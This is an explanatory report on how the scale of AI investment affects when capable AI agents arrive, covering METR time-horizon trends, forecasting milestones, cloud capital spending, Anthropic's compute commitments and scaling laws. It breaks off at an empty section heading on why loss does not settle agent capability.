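# How the scale of AI investment affects when capable AI agents arrive

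## What is being forecast, and the terms needed

Companies build artificial intelligence (AI) systems by running very large computations on specialised chips. A company that spends more on chips, the buildings that house them and electricity can put more computing into its next system. Forecasters therefore treat investment as one of the things that affect when AI will be able to do long, difficult work with little human help, though they disagree about how much it matters.

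People disagree about what would happen if the whole industry doubled its yearly spending on AI and kept it doubled. A system able to run a months-long software project unaided might arrive a few months sooner, or years sooner if a shortage of computing power is the main constraint. The date might also not change at all, because the real obstacle is a missing idea or because the extra money goes into serving customers instead of research. Choosing between these answers requires some agreement on what kind of system people mean and what would count as its arrival.

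### From language model to agent

Most of today's leading AI systems are built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one fragment at a time. The model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units, loosely inspired by brain cells, with connections of varying strength between them. Researchers call those strengths weights, and they are set by training rather than by hand. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) explains that a training procedure adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes, over billions or trillions of examples. Nearly all leading models use a design called the transformer, in which a mechanism called attention picks out the parts of the input that matter most for the next prediction.

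A model on its own only turns an input into an output. To make an agent, developers put the model inside software, usually called a scaffold, that gives it tools and runs it in a loop. If the task is to fix a program that crashes, for example, the scaffold sends the model a description of the fault and a list of the commands it may use. The model outputs a command, such as one to open a file. The scaffold runs the command and adds the result to the model's next input. The model might then output commands to change a line and run the tests. If the tests fail, the scaffold adds the error message to the next input as feedback. The growing record of these steps serves as the agent's memory, often along with notes that it saves to files. The loop ends when the tests pass or the budget runs out.

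The same model weights can power both a chatbot that answers one question and an agent that works through two hundred steps. A capable agent is an AI system that carries out long, multi-step work towards a goal with little human help. "Long" and "little" are matters of degree, so forecasters need a scale.

Developers use computing for three different purposes, and the difference matters a good deal once money enters the picture.

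Training produces the model's weights. The first stage, pre-training, exposes the model to a huge amount of text and other data. According to Bengio and colleagues, this takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Post-training then refines the model. One important post-training method is reinforcement learning, in which the developer's software rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. It works most directly in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer.

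Experiments are the trials that researchers run to find out what to train and how. A team might test a new way of filtering data on a small model before using it on a large one, and many such ideas never reach a released product. "Compute" means computing power or the amount of it that a job uses. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a quantitative forecast from a research group that studies AI timelines, counts experiment compute as an input to progress, separate from researchers' labour. Research compute is the compute used for both training and experiments.

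Inference means running the finished model, whether for customers or for the company's own staff. It does not change the model's weights, but it can affect what the system achieves, because newer "reasoning" models write out intermediate steps before they answer and often do better when they have enough computing power to write more of them. Inference also overlaps somewhat with training, because in reinforcement learning the model must produce a great many attempts before the software can reward any of them.

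### Measuring an agent by the length of its tasks

Many forecasts are based on the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task that an agent is expected to complete with a stated reliability, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a human expert needs, not how long the agent takes.

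METR arrives at the number in several steps. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' relevant experience on average, to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task comes with a success test that a computer can apply. The geometric mean of the successful human times becomes the length of the task, though for some tasks METR has to fall back on an estimate. The agent then attempts every task six times. Finally METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the results, which runs from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. If *t* is the human time for a task and *h* the agent's 50% horizon, the fitted chance of success is

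1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *b* sets how steeply success falls off. At *t* = *h* the chance is exactly one half. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is the shorter length at which the same curve passes 80%.

METR (2026) describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to two hours of human work, and agents tend to finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Labour is serial when later steps depend on earlier ones, as in debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes faults that make sense only in the light of the earlier ones. A thousand separate one-hour problems do not add up to a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could share them out. The 50% is an average over tasks, and success rates on individual tasks can differ widely. When METR tested GPT-5,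 an OpenAI model with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes at the time, on tasks of roughly that length, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human yardstick is someone new to the project, such as a fresh hire. How well tidy software tasks represent other kinds of work is disputed.

Still, the measure places very different systems on one scale. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, could complete only tasks that take a programmer about two seconds, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. One of the longest tasks in METR's collection, which takes a human programmer about eight hours, requires adding custom graphics-chip code to a tool for trade executions while keeping every existing function intact.

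Between 2019 and 2025, the time horizon of the leading models doubled about every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a January revision with more tasks and more long ones, left that long-run figure unchanged at 196 days. The revised doubling times for recent models are much shorter, at 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Part of the acceleration came from the revision itself. Using the old tasks, METR had estimated a doubling time of 165 days since 2023. The new tasks lowered the scores of two versions of GPT-4 and raised those of later models, which steepened the trend. The AI Futures Project's two main forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, looked at the same evidence in the spring and chose slightly slower rates. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo put the current doubling time at 4 months and Lifland at 4.5, both down from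 5.5.

By then the models were becoming too capable for the test to measure well. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, had predicted in January that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March thought that much too conservative. METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

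METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new collection includes more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That is close to twice the long-run pace, though somewhat slower than in January, when the doubling time was 89 days.

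The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than their level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This is mildly reassuring for forecasting dates, because an error that shifts every model's horizon by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time.

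### Doublings and orders of magnitude

Quantities in AI tend to grow by multiplication, while people's intuitions about growth are mostly about addition. Going from 1 to 10 adds 9 and going from 10 to 100 adds 90, but both steps multiply the starting figure by ten. On a logarithmic scale, which measures growth in multiples, both steps are the same size, called one order of magnitude. An agent whose horizon doubles at a steady rate takes as long to get from one hour to ten as from ten hours to a hundred.

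A tenfold rise, or one order of magnitude, is about 3.3 doublings, so multiplying the doubling time by 3.3 gives the time needed for a tenfold rise. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the second.

| METR's estimate | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Time for a tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models of 2019–2025 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 21 months |
| Models since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold | 14 months |
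| Models since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 10 months |
| Update of November 2026 | about 3.6 months | 10-fold | 12 months |

Small differences in the second column lead to large differences in the third. Going from a working week (40 hours) to a working year (about 2,000 hours) takes between five and six doublings, which is about 20 months at 3.6 months per doubling, or three years at the long-run rate.

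However, equal steps on the scale need not be equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted the results for 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and those that take about 30. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore far easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. Some of the past trend may have come from this easier range.

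The effect of extra spending on computing depends on the proportional increase. One more unit doubles the computing of a developer that has one unit, but adds only 1% for a developer that has a hundred. The effect also depends on how fast spending was already growing. If a developer's computing already doubles every year, an extra one-off doubling puts it twelve months ahead. A capable agent would arrive twelve months earlier only if progress depended on computing alone.

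### Milestones in place of "AGI"

A trend in AI capability gives a date only once someone sets the level it has to reach. The traditional threshold is artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which means roughly an AI that can do almost everything a person can. That definition is imprecise, and small differences in wording can change the forecast. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task, and 2116 for the point when all human occupations become fully automatable. The dates are 69 years apart, even though a machine that is better at every task should be able to do every job. Two forecasters who disagree about the date of AGI may therefore disagree only about what the term means.

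The group has largely given up the term in its own forecasts and uses narrower thresholds. Two of them matter most here.

An Automated Coder is an AI that can do all of the programming at a leading AI company. The AI Futures Project's test is whether the company would sooner lay off every human software engineer than stop using AI for software engineering. Human engineers may still be useful at that point, because the company only has to need them less than it needs the AI.

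A Superhuman AI Researcher can do all of AI research well enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human team without AI. It differs from an Automated Coder in research taste, the AI Futures Project's term for skill at setting directions, choosing which experiments to run and learning from the results. A company with an Automated Coder can write the code for any experiment almost at once, but it still has to pick the experiments worth running and has limited computing power to run them.

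Thresholds like these describe what an AI can replace inside one kind of organisation, so someone with access to the company could in principle check whether they had been met. They also mark the points where AI would begin to change the speed of AI research. But to turn METR's trend into a date for the Automated Coder, a forecaster must still guess what time horizon such a system would need, and these guesses change. In early 2026, Kokotajlo cut the required 80% horizon from three years of human work to one after being impressed by Claude Opus 4.6.

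### From money to a date

Higher spending can lead to an earlier arrival through several steps. First, a company must turn the money into research compute. It has to obtain chips and power, then use them for training and experiments even though customers want the same chips for inference. The research compute must then produce more capable models, through larger training runs or through algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that get a more capable model out of the same amount of computing. Researchers find those methods largely by experiment. Finally, the arrival date depends on how far away the chosen milestone is and how fast capability is improving.

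Each of these links may pass on only part of a change. The AI Futures Project expects that computing, labour and data will not keep growing at the same rates forever, and says that slowdowns in chip production, investment, recruitment or energy could bend the capability trend downwards. But it also says that capability feeds back into research. As agents take over more of the coding and later the choice of experiments, a given amount of computing may yield faster progress than it did when people did all the work.

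## From money to research compute

TrendForce, a market research firm, expects capital spending by nine large cloud companies to reach about $957 billion in 2026, 106% more than in 2025. In October it raised its forecast for growth in 2027 from 50% to 60%, which would bring the total above $1.5 trillion (EconoTimes, *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion*, 2026). The nine companies are Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle in the United States, and ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu in China.

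Only a small part of this money pays for research compute, and headlines often mix up several different sums.

### Capital expenditure, compute bills and training runs

Capital expenditure is the largest of them. It pays for land, buildings, power equipment, networks and ordinary servers as well as AI chips, and at Amazon it also pays for warehouses. TrendForce puts worldwide revenue from AI servers at about $479 billion in 2026. Even if the nine companies bought every AI server sold that year, those servers would account for only half of their capital expenditure.

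An AI developer's yearly compute bill is much smaller. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use, mostly from cloud companies. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources going into AI. That bill covers serving customers as well as research.

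A single training run costs even less. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, a model from early 2025, on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. The middle of those ranges gives a cost of about $400 million.

The sums also overlap. If Google buys chips and rents them to Anthropic, the purchase appears immediately in Google's capital expenditure and then, over several years, in Anthropic's compute bill. Adding the two figures would count the same chips twice. Anthropic's own capital expenditure in the first half of 2026 was $482 million (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*), about a twentieth of what it spent on computing.

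### What Anthropic has spent and what it has promised

Anthropic published detailed accounts in October 2026, when it applied to sell shares to the public. Its compute and infrastructure expense for the first half of the year was $8.945 billion, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Of that, $5.6 billion came in the second quarter. The expense was nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You).

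These are bills for computing that Anthropic has already used. The amounts it has promised to pay in future are far larger, and the reported totals vary widely. Reuters reported $518 billion in a story that appeared in KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals that cannot be*. Forlini (2026) gave a higher figure in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, and Mowshowitz (2026) put the total at roughly $800 billion in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Anthropic then published its own totals in two November amendments. Rijo (2026) covers the earlier amendment in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, and EconoTimes (2026) covers the later one in *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*.

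| Total | Reported by | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $518 billion | KSL | Deals with six partners in a draft prospectus |
| $542–567 billion | Forlini | $417 billion of deals, plus an estimated $125–150 billion of computing for 2028–2031 |
| Roughly $800 billion | Mowshowitz | Compute commitments in the October filing, rounded |
| $895.4 billion | Rijo | All purchase commitments and leases, in the amendment of 2 November |
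| $900.9 billion | EconoTimes | The same measure in the amendment of 10 November |

The $518 billion consists of $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $31.4 billion for Microsoft, $161.2 billion of equipment leases linked to the chip company Broadcom, up to $84.5 billion for Elon Musk's xAI and about $20 billion for the chip maker AMD. Anthropic can cancel most of the xAI deal on 90 days' notice. The deals other than xAI and AMD make up 80% of the total, which matches the share that Anthropic described as non-cancellable or payable regardless of use.

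Forlini's figure is the top of a range, and it includes computing that Anthropic left out of its own table of commitments. Forlini also dates the $417 billion to 31 December 2025, which looks like a mistake. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, from the trade newsletter Global Data Center Hub (2026), reports that Anthropic had only $54.6 billion of purchase commitments at that date and about $50.2 billion of leases that had not yet started. By June 2026 the purchase commitments had reached $265.6 billion and the leases $321.4 billion, and agreements made after June added about $245 billion. These three figures add up to $832 billion, close to Mowshowitz's round number, but the categories overlap, so the sum is only a rough guide.

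The November totals are the most complete, but not all of that money is certain to be paid. About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion comes from agreements that one side can still end, or that depend on conditions such as a supplier finding finance, a site or regulatory approval, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). The total excludes another $150–175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under agreements that do not fix an amount.

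The payment schedule is more useful than the total for forecasting the next few years. Only $70.7 billion of the $900.9 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, and about half falls due by the end of 2030. Anthropic was spending at a rate of about $40 billion a year in the third quarter. If that rate quadruples every year, as in You's estimate, the next four quarters would cost about $100 billion, and Anthropic would have to find about $30 billion of computing beyond what it has reserved.

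### How developers divide their computing

The best-known breakdown of a developer's compute spending covers OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI based it on figures reported by The Information and The New York Times: $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research. The research figure was an accounting charge that spread the cost over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years and so counted $2 billion. Because OpenAI has not explained how it separates training from research, Epoch AI combined them into about $5 billion of research and development. It estimated that the final training runs for the models OpenAI released cost roughly $500 million.

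That leaves about $4.5 billion, or two thirds of the compute bill, for experiments and other research, such as generating artificial training data and training models the company never releases. The figures are approximate. They come from documents that investors saw in September 2024, so the last quarter is a projection, and they presumably leave out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products.

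Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, have since published enough to compare their spending with OpenAI's. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final training runs made up 22.6% of research and development compute spending at MiniMax, 12.3% at Z.ai and 9.6% at OpenAI. They were a minority at all three, even though MiniMax spent only $141 million on R&D compute and Z.ai $216 million, compared with OpenAI's $5 billion. MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model, whose training cost is very uncertain. Without that model, the share drops to about 12%.

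Experiments account for a smaller share of computation than of spending because their chips sit idle while researchers fix bugs, restart failed jobs or decide what to try next. During a final training run, engineers keep the chips busy. If experiments receive 90% of the money but use their chips a third as efficiently as final training runs do, they account for 75% of the computation.

The share of OpenAI's compute that goes to research has fallen since 2024. Epoch AI reports that the company split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and inference. If OpenAI's $50 billion compute budget for 2026 is about three times its 2025 budget, the 2025 budget was about $17 billion, and research got a little over $8 billion. That is close to the roughly $9 billion Epoch AI had earlier projected for research and development. By these estimates, total compute spending grew about 2.5-fold from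 2024 to 2025, but research spending grew only about 1.7-fold. An even split in 2026 would give research $25 billion, while a one-third share would give it a little under $17 billion.

Efficiency gains may ease this competition between customers and researchers. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li compares the world's capacity to run AI agents, which grew 4.6-fold, with its raw computing capacity, which grew 2.6-fold. The same amount of computing could therefore do almost 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. A developer can use that gain to free chips for research or to sell more agent work.

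Research compute also has competing uses. During one week in July 2026, about 6% of Anthropic's research and development compute went to safety work and about 12% to research driven by AI systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Anthropic wants the public to have such figures and proposes ways to produce them in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

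### A worked example

Suppose a cloud company spends $1 billion in capital expenditure on AI chips, and each chip costs $50,000, including its share of the server, network, building and power equipment. The company gets 20,000 chips, which we assume last five years.

Five years is 43,800 hours, so each chip costs about $1.14 per hour of its life. The owner also has to pay for electricity, staff and interest, and wants a profit. A rental price of about $2 per hour, which Epoch AI treats as typical for an H100, is therefore plausible.

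An H100-class chip can perform at most about 9.89 × 10^14 operations (single additions or multiplications) per second. In practice it does much less useful work, because it spends time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Utilisation is the fraction of the maximum that a job achieves. Denain and Wu assume 15–35% for pre-training on a closely related chip, and less for reinforcement learning. With 30% utilisation and half of the computing going to research, the yearly amount is

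chips × seconds in a year × peak speed × utilisation × research share

= 20,000 × 31.5 million × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.3 × 0.5

≈ 9.4 × 10^25 operations.

If a tenth of this goes into a final training run, the run gets about 9 × 10^24 operations. Epoch AI's estimated range for the training compute of GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, starts at 10^25 operations. So $1 billion of capital expenditure supports roughly one training run a year at the low end of that range, along with the experiments behind it and an equal amount of computing for customers.

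Because the formula is a product, a proportional change in any one factor changes the result by the same proportion. A fall in the research share from 74% to 50%, which is roughly what happened at OpenAI between 2024 and 2025, cuts the research computing that each dollar buys by about a third. If chips become useless after three years instead of five, they provide the same computing in the first year but 40% less in total. Because chips last several years, most of the computing bought with 2026's capital expenditure will arrive after 2026.

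### When prices rise

Spending can also grow without adding much computing. TrendForce expects AI server revenue to rise 92%, from about $479 billion to nearly $920 billion in 2027, while server shipments rise only about 36%. Revenue per server would therefore rise about 41%.

Part of that increase reflects better machines. Buyers are moving to systems that fill a whole rack with tightly connected chips, and a rack of the newest chips does more work than an older one. But TrendForce also attributes its higher spending forecast to more expensive servers, scarce components, and some suppliers wanting payment in advance. Memory is the main shortage, and an AI chip is of little use without a large amount of fast memory beside it to hold the model's weights.

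If memory makes up a fifth of a server's cost and the price of memory doubles, the server costs 20% more and computes no faster. A company with a fixed budget would then get about 17% less computing. Prepayments affect timing, because a company that pays $10 billion in 2026 to reserve memory for 2027 raises its spending a year before its computing increases. When factories are already full, the payment may only move the company ahead of another buyer.

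It is hard to say how much of the increase is pure inflation. IDC, another market research firm, reported that worldwide server revenue rose 52% in the second quarter of 2026, while the number of units rose only 15.4%. But Dell said its AI server revenue had doubled mainly because it sold more units, and less because of higher prices.

Counting computing power is a more direct check. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) finds that the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024. Capital expenditure is growing about 2.1-fold in 2026. If the computing trend has held in 2026, each dollar buys about a fifth more computing than it did a year ago, so treating a doubling of spending as a doubling of computing is roughly right for this year. That assumption could fail in 2027 if memory stays scarce.

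### What money cannot speed up at will

At short notice, extra money mostly moves existing chips from one user to another, so one developer can grow quickly by outbidding the others, but the whole industry cannot. Anthropic needed more computing in the third quarter of 2026 than it had reserved, and spent $5.0 billion on short-term contracts. It said this computing cost significantly more than comparable computing under its multi-year deals, and the expense helped turn a $974 million operating profit in the second quarter into a $567 million loss, as Rijo reports. Some chips move between rivals, as when SpaceX, which now owns xAI, rents part of its capacity to Anthropic and Google.

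Adding to the world's supply of AI compute is slow. A chip factory takes years to build and equip, and each batch of chips then takes months to make. Memory comes from separate factories with the same delays. A data centre needs a site, permits, a building, transformers and cooling. It can also need as much electricity as a city, and getting a grid connection can take longer than constructing the building.

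Anthropic plans around these delays by contracting for computing capacity 12 to 18 months before it can use it, according to Global Data Center Hub. It commits to buildings early and puts off the larger spending on chips so that it can install the best ones available when each building is ready. Some of its planned sites will generate their own power from natural gas. Money helps get new power plants built, because a power company can finance one much more easily when a customer has promised to pay for 20 years. Global Data Center Hub still regards power as the tightest constraint in the filing.

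Edelman and Ho, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, argued that such delays will slow growth in computing. They estimated that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the lead time between starting a project and being able to use it. A small expansion can fit into existing buildings, but a larger one needs a new data centre, and one larger still needs new power plants and chip factories. Investors are also unsure whether the bigger project will be profitable, so they have reason to wait for the results of one step before they fund the next.

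Suppose, for example, that the first tenfold increase takes one year, the second two and the third three, and that investors wait for each to finish before starting the next. Computing then grows a thousandfold in six years, when it would have taken three at the original pace. During the third increase, it grows only about 2.2-fold per year.

The slowdown had not reached the leading developers by 2026. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, according to Epoch AI, and its compute budget is tripling this year. Anthropic's commitments grew from about $100 billion to $900 billion in less than a year, well before investors could know what the new capacity would earn.

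But the lead times are real, and they are getting longer. Some of Anthropic's plans are for computing that will arrive between 2028 and 2031. The leading developers have also been growing faster than the world's supply of new chips by taking a larger share of it, and that share cannot keep growing indefinitely. Even after raising its forecast, TrendForce expects capital expenditure to grow by 60% in 2027, down from 106% in 2026. Edelman and Ho may have been right that longer lead times will slow the growth of compute, but expected the slowdown too early.

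### Could a government go faster?

A government might be able to get past some of these limits. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated how large an "AI Manhattan Project" in the United States could become if the government pooled the country's AI chips and spent the same share of national income as the Apollo programme did at its peak, or about $244 billion a year. By its estimate, the project could carry out a training run of about 2 × 10^29 operations by the end of 2027, roughly 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's. This would require the equivalent of about 27 million H100 chips.

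Private companies have already passed that budget. The nine cloud companies in TrendForce's estimate are together spending almost four times as much in 2026, though not all of it is for AI and four of the nine are Chinese. The number of chips no longer looks out of reach either. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. Two more years of fourfold annual growth would bring that to about 28 million at the end of 2027, the same date as the imagined state project.

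A government could still concentrate computing power more than a company does. OpenAI has to serve around a billion users and spends most of its research compute on experiments, whereas a state could put nearly all of its chips into one training run. It could also give its sites priority for power and permits. But it would have to buy chips and memory from the same factories, which are already at capacity.

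### Whether the money will last

So far, rapid revenue growth has made the spending easier to justify. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) adds up the annualized recent revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. The total tripled in 2024, grew more than fourfold in 2025, and rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in roughly the first eight months of 2026, a pace that companies this large almost never reach.

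Anthropic's accounts also support the optimists. In the second quarter it earned $2.08 for every dollar it spent on computing, up from about 70 cents at the end of 2025, and it held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to Tully. In mid-November it set terms for a share sale of up to $64.35 billion. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that the company plans for growth near the bottom tenth of what it thinks possible, so that it can meet its obligations if demand falls short.

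The commitments look more manageable when spread out by year. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of them by the end of 2030, or about $106 billion a year. Its third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion is equivalent to $68 billion a year. Revenue would have to grow by a little over half to cover the average annual computing bill, and by more to cover staff and other expenses. It grew by 47% between the second and third quarters.

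Sceptics point out that the revenue, unlike the costs, is not fixed. According to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026), about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June its customers were contractually committed to only about $10.8 billion of future business. Anthropic is trying to move them to multi-year contracts by offering discounts, but these reduce its revenue per unit of computing.

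Third-quarter results partly supported the sceptics. Growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47%, and revenue per dollar of computing fell to about $1.70. Mowshowitz attributes the slower growth partly to unpopular Claude models and a strong rival from OpenAI. If he is right, demand for AI was healthy but went to other companies, which would be bad for Anthropic but would leave the industry's total spending much the same.

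The cloud companies pay for buildings and chips years before the rent covers the cost. S&P Global Ratings, a credit rating agency, expects Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX all to spend more cash than their operations bring in during both 2026 and 2027, with no recovery until 2029 (Gibson, 2026, *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027*). The companies are filling the gap with debt, new shares and leases. S&P generally assumes in its models that from 2028 revenue will grow faster and capital expenditure will grow more slowly. If the revenue comes late, lenders will have to wait longer or the companies will have to cut back.

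The Bank of England warned in November 2026 that this borrowing is adding to risks in the global financial system. Reuters (2026) reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Anthropic's deals are an example of this circularity. Google, Amazon and Microsoft have invested in Anthropic, rent computing to it, buy its models and compete with it. AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares and to supply it with more than $20 billion of computing. When the same few companies are one another's investors, suppliers and customers, a fall in demand for AI can hurt all of them at once, and funding could shrink across the industry.

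Finance is therefore more likely to limit the growth of spending than to undo what companies have already built. If Anthropic's spending on computing kept quadrupling from its current $40 billion a year, it would reach $160 billion by the third quarter of 2027 and $640 billion a year later. The last figure is two thirds of what all nine cloud companies are spending on capital assets in 2026. Revenue would have to grow almost as fast, and no company of that size has sustained such growth. Finance probably won't become the limit for another year or two. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, concludes from Anthropic's build-out that finance is unlikely to be the first thing to limit computing growth at the leading developers. For now, chips, memory and power are more likely to limit it.

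## From research compute to more capable agents

A developer with more computing power can use it to train a larger model, give the model more practice on tasks, let finished agents work for longer, or run more experiments to find better methods. All four can make agents more capable, but the returns diminish differently for each.

### Larger training runs

Researchers understand the returns to pre-training best. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, and training raises the probability of the token that came next in the text. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over a large body of text, so a lower loss means better predictions. Perplexity is the same measure on another scale, and loss is its logarithm.

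Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, worked out how loss depends on the size of the model and the amount of text. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network, mostly weights), on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. In slightly different notation, the formula they fitted is

loss = *m* + *a*/*N*^*p* + *b*/*D*^*q*

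where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The minimum, *m*, is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The middle term is the penalty for having a limited number of parameters, and the last term is the penalty for training on a limited amount of text. A larger model trained on the same text reduces only the middle term, so the developer needs more of both. Training takes roughly 6*ND* operations, which means that doubling both quadruples the computing.

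In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues had suggested that a model trained with ten times as much computing should be 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times. They tested this by training Chinchilla with the same computing as an existing model, Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and over four times the text. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests and needed less computing to run.

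The constants needed a correction. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from the original charts and found that the fitting software had stopped too early. Their version is

loss = 1.8172 + 482.01/*N*^0.3478 + 2085.43/*D*^0.3658

and it implies a best ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. The table below applies it to Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, and then multiplies the computing by ten in each row at the same ratio. The costs assume $2 per chip-hour and 30% utilisation, as in the earlier example.

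| Training operations | Rough cost | Predicted loss | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10^23 | $1.1 million | 1.974 | – |
| 5.9 × 10^24 | $11 million | 1.921 | 0.053 |
| 5.9 × 10^25 | $110 million | 1.886 | 0.035 |
| 5.9 × 10^26 | $1.1 billion | 1.863 | 0.023 |

Each tenfold increase in cost removes about a third of the remaining loss above the minimum, so each improvement is about a third smaller than the one before. Across the table, the typical probability the model gives to the correct token rises from 13.9% to 15.5%, and it could never exceed 16.2% however much the developer spent.

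The lower rows are far outside the range that Hoffmann and colleagues tested. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula's predictions got worse as the gap in compute between the small and large training runs widened, so the third decimal place means little, but the diminishing returns are real. The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is best only for a developer that wants the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that many developers deliberately train a smaller model on much more text because it is cheaper to run for customers.

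In early 2025, it looked as though the gains from scaling up pre-training might be running out. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) cited reports of disappointing returns and noted that GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3, which had the largest known training runs, did not seem much better than models trained with far less compute.

OpenAI's own figures, however, now suggest that pretraining is not plateauing. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of its code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, and is below 0.8 for the newest models. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight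 lines to these data and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, also concludes from this that pretraining is still improving, and the data are hard to read any other way. They don't show how much of the drop came from more compute and how much from better data or methods.

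### Why loss does not settle what an agent can do

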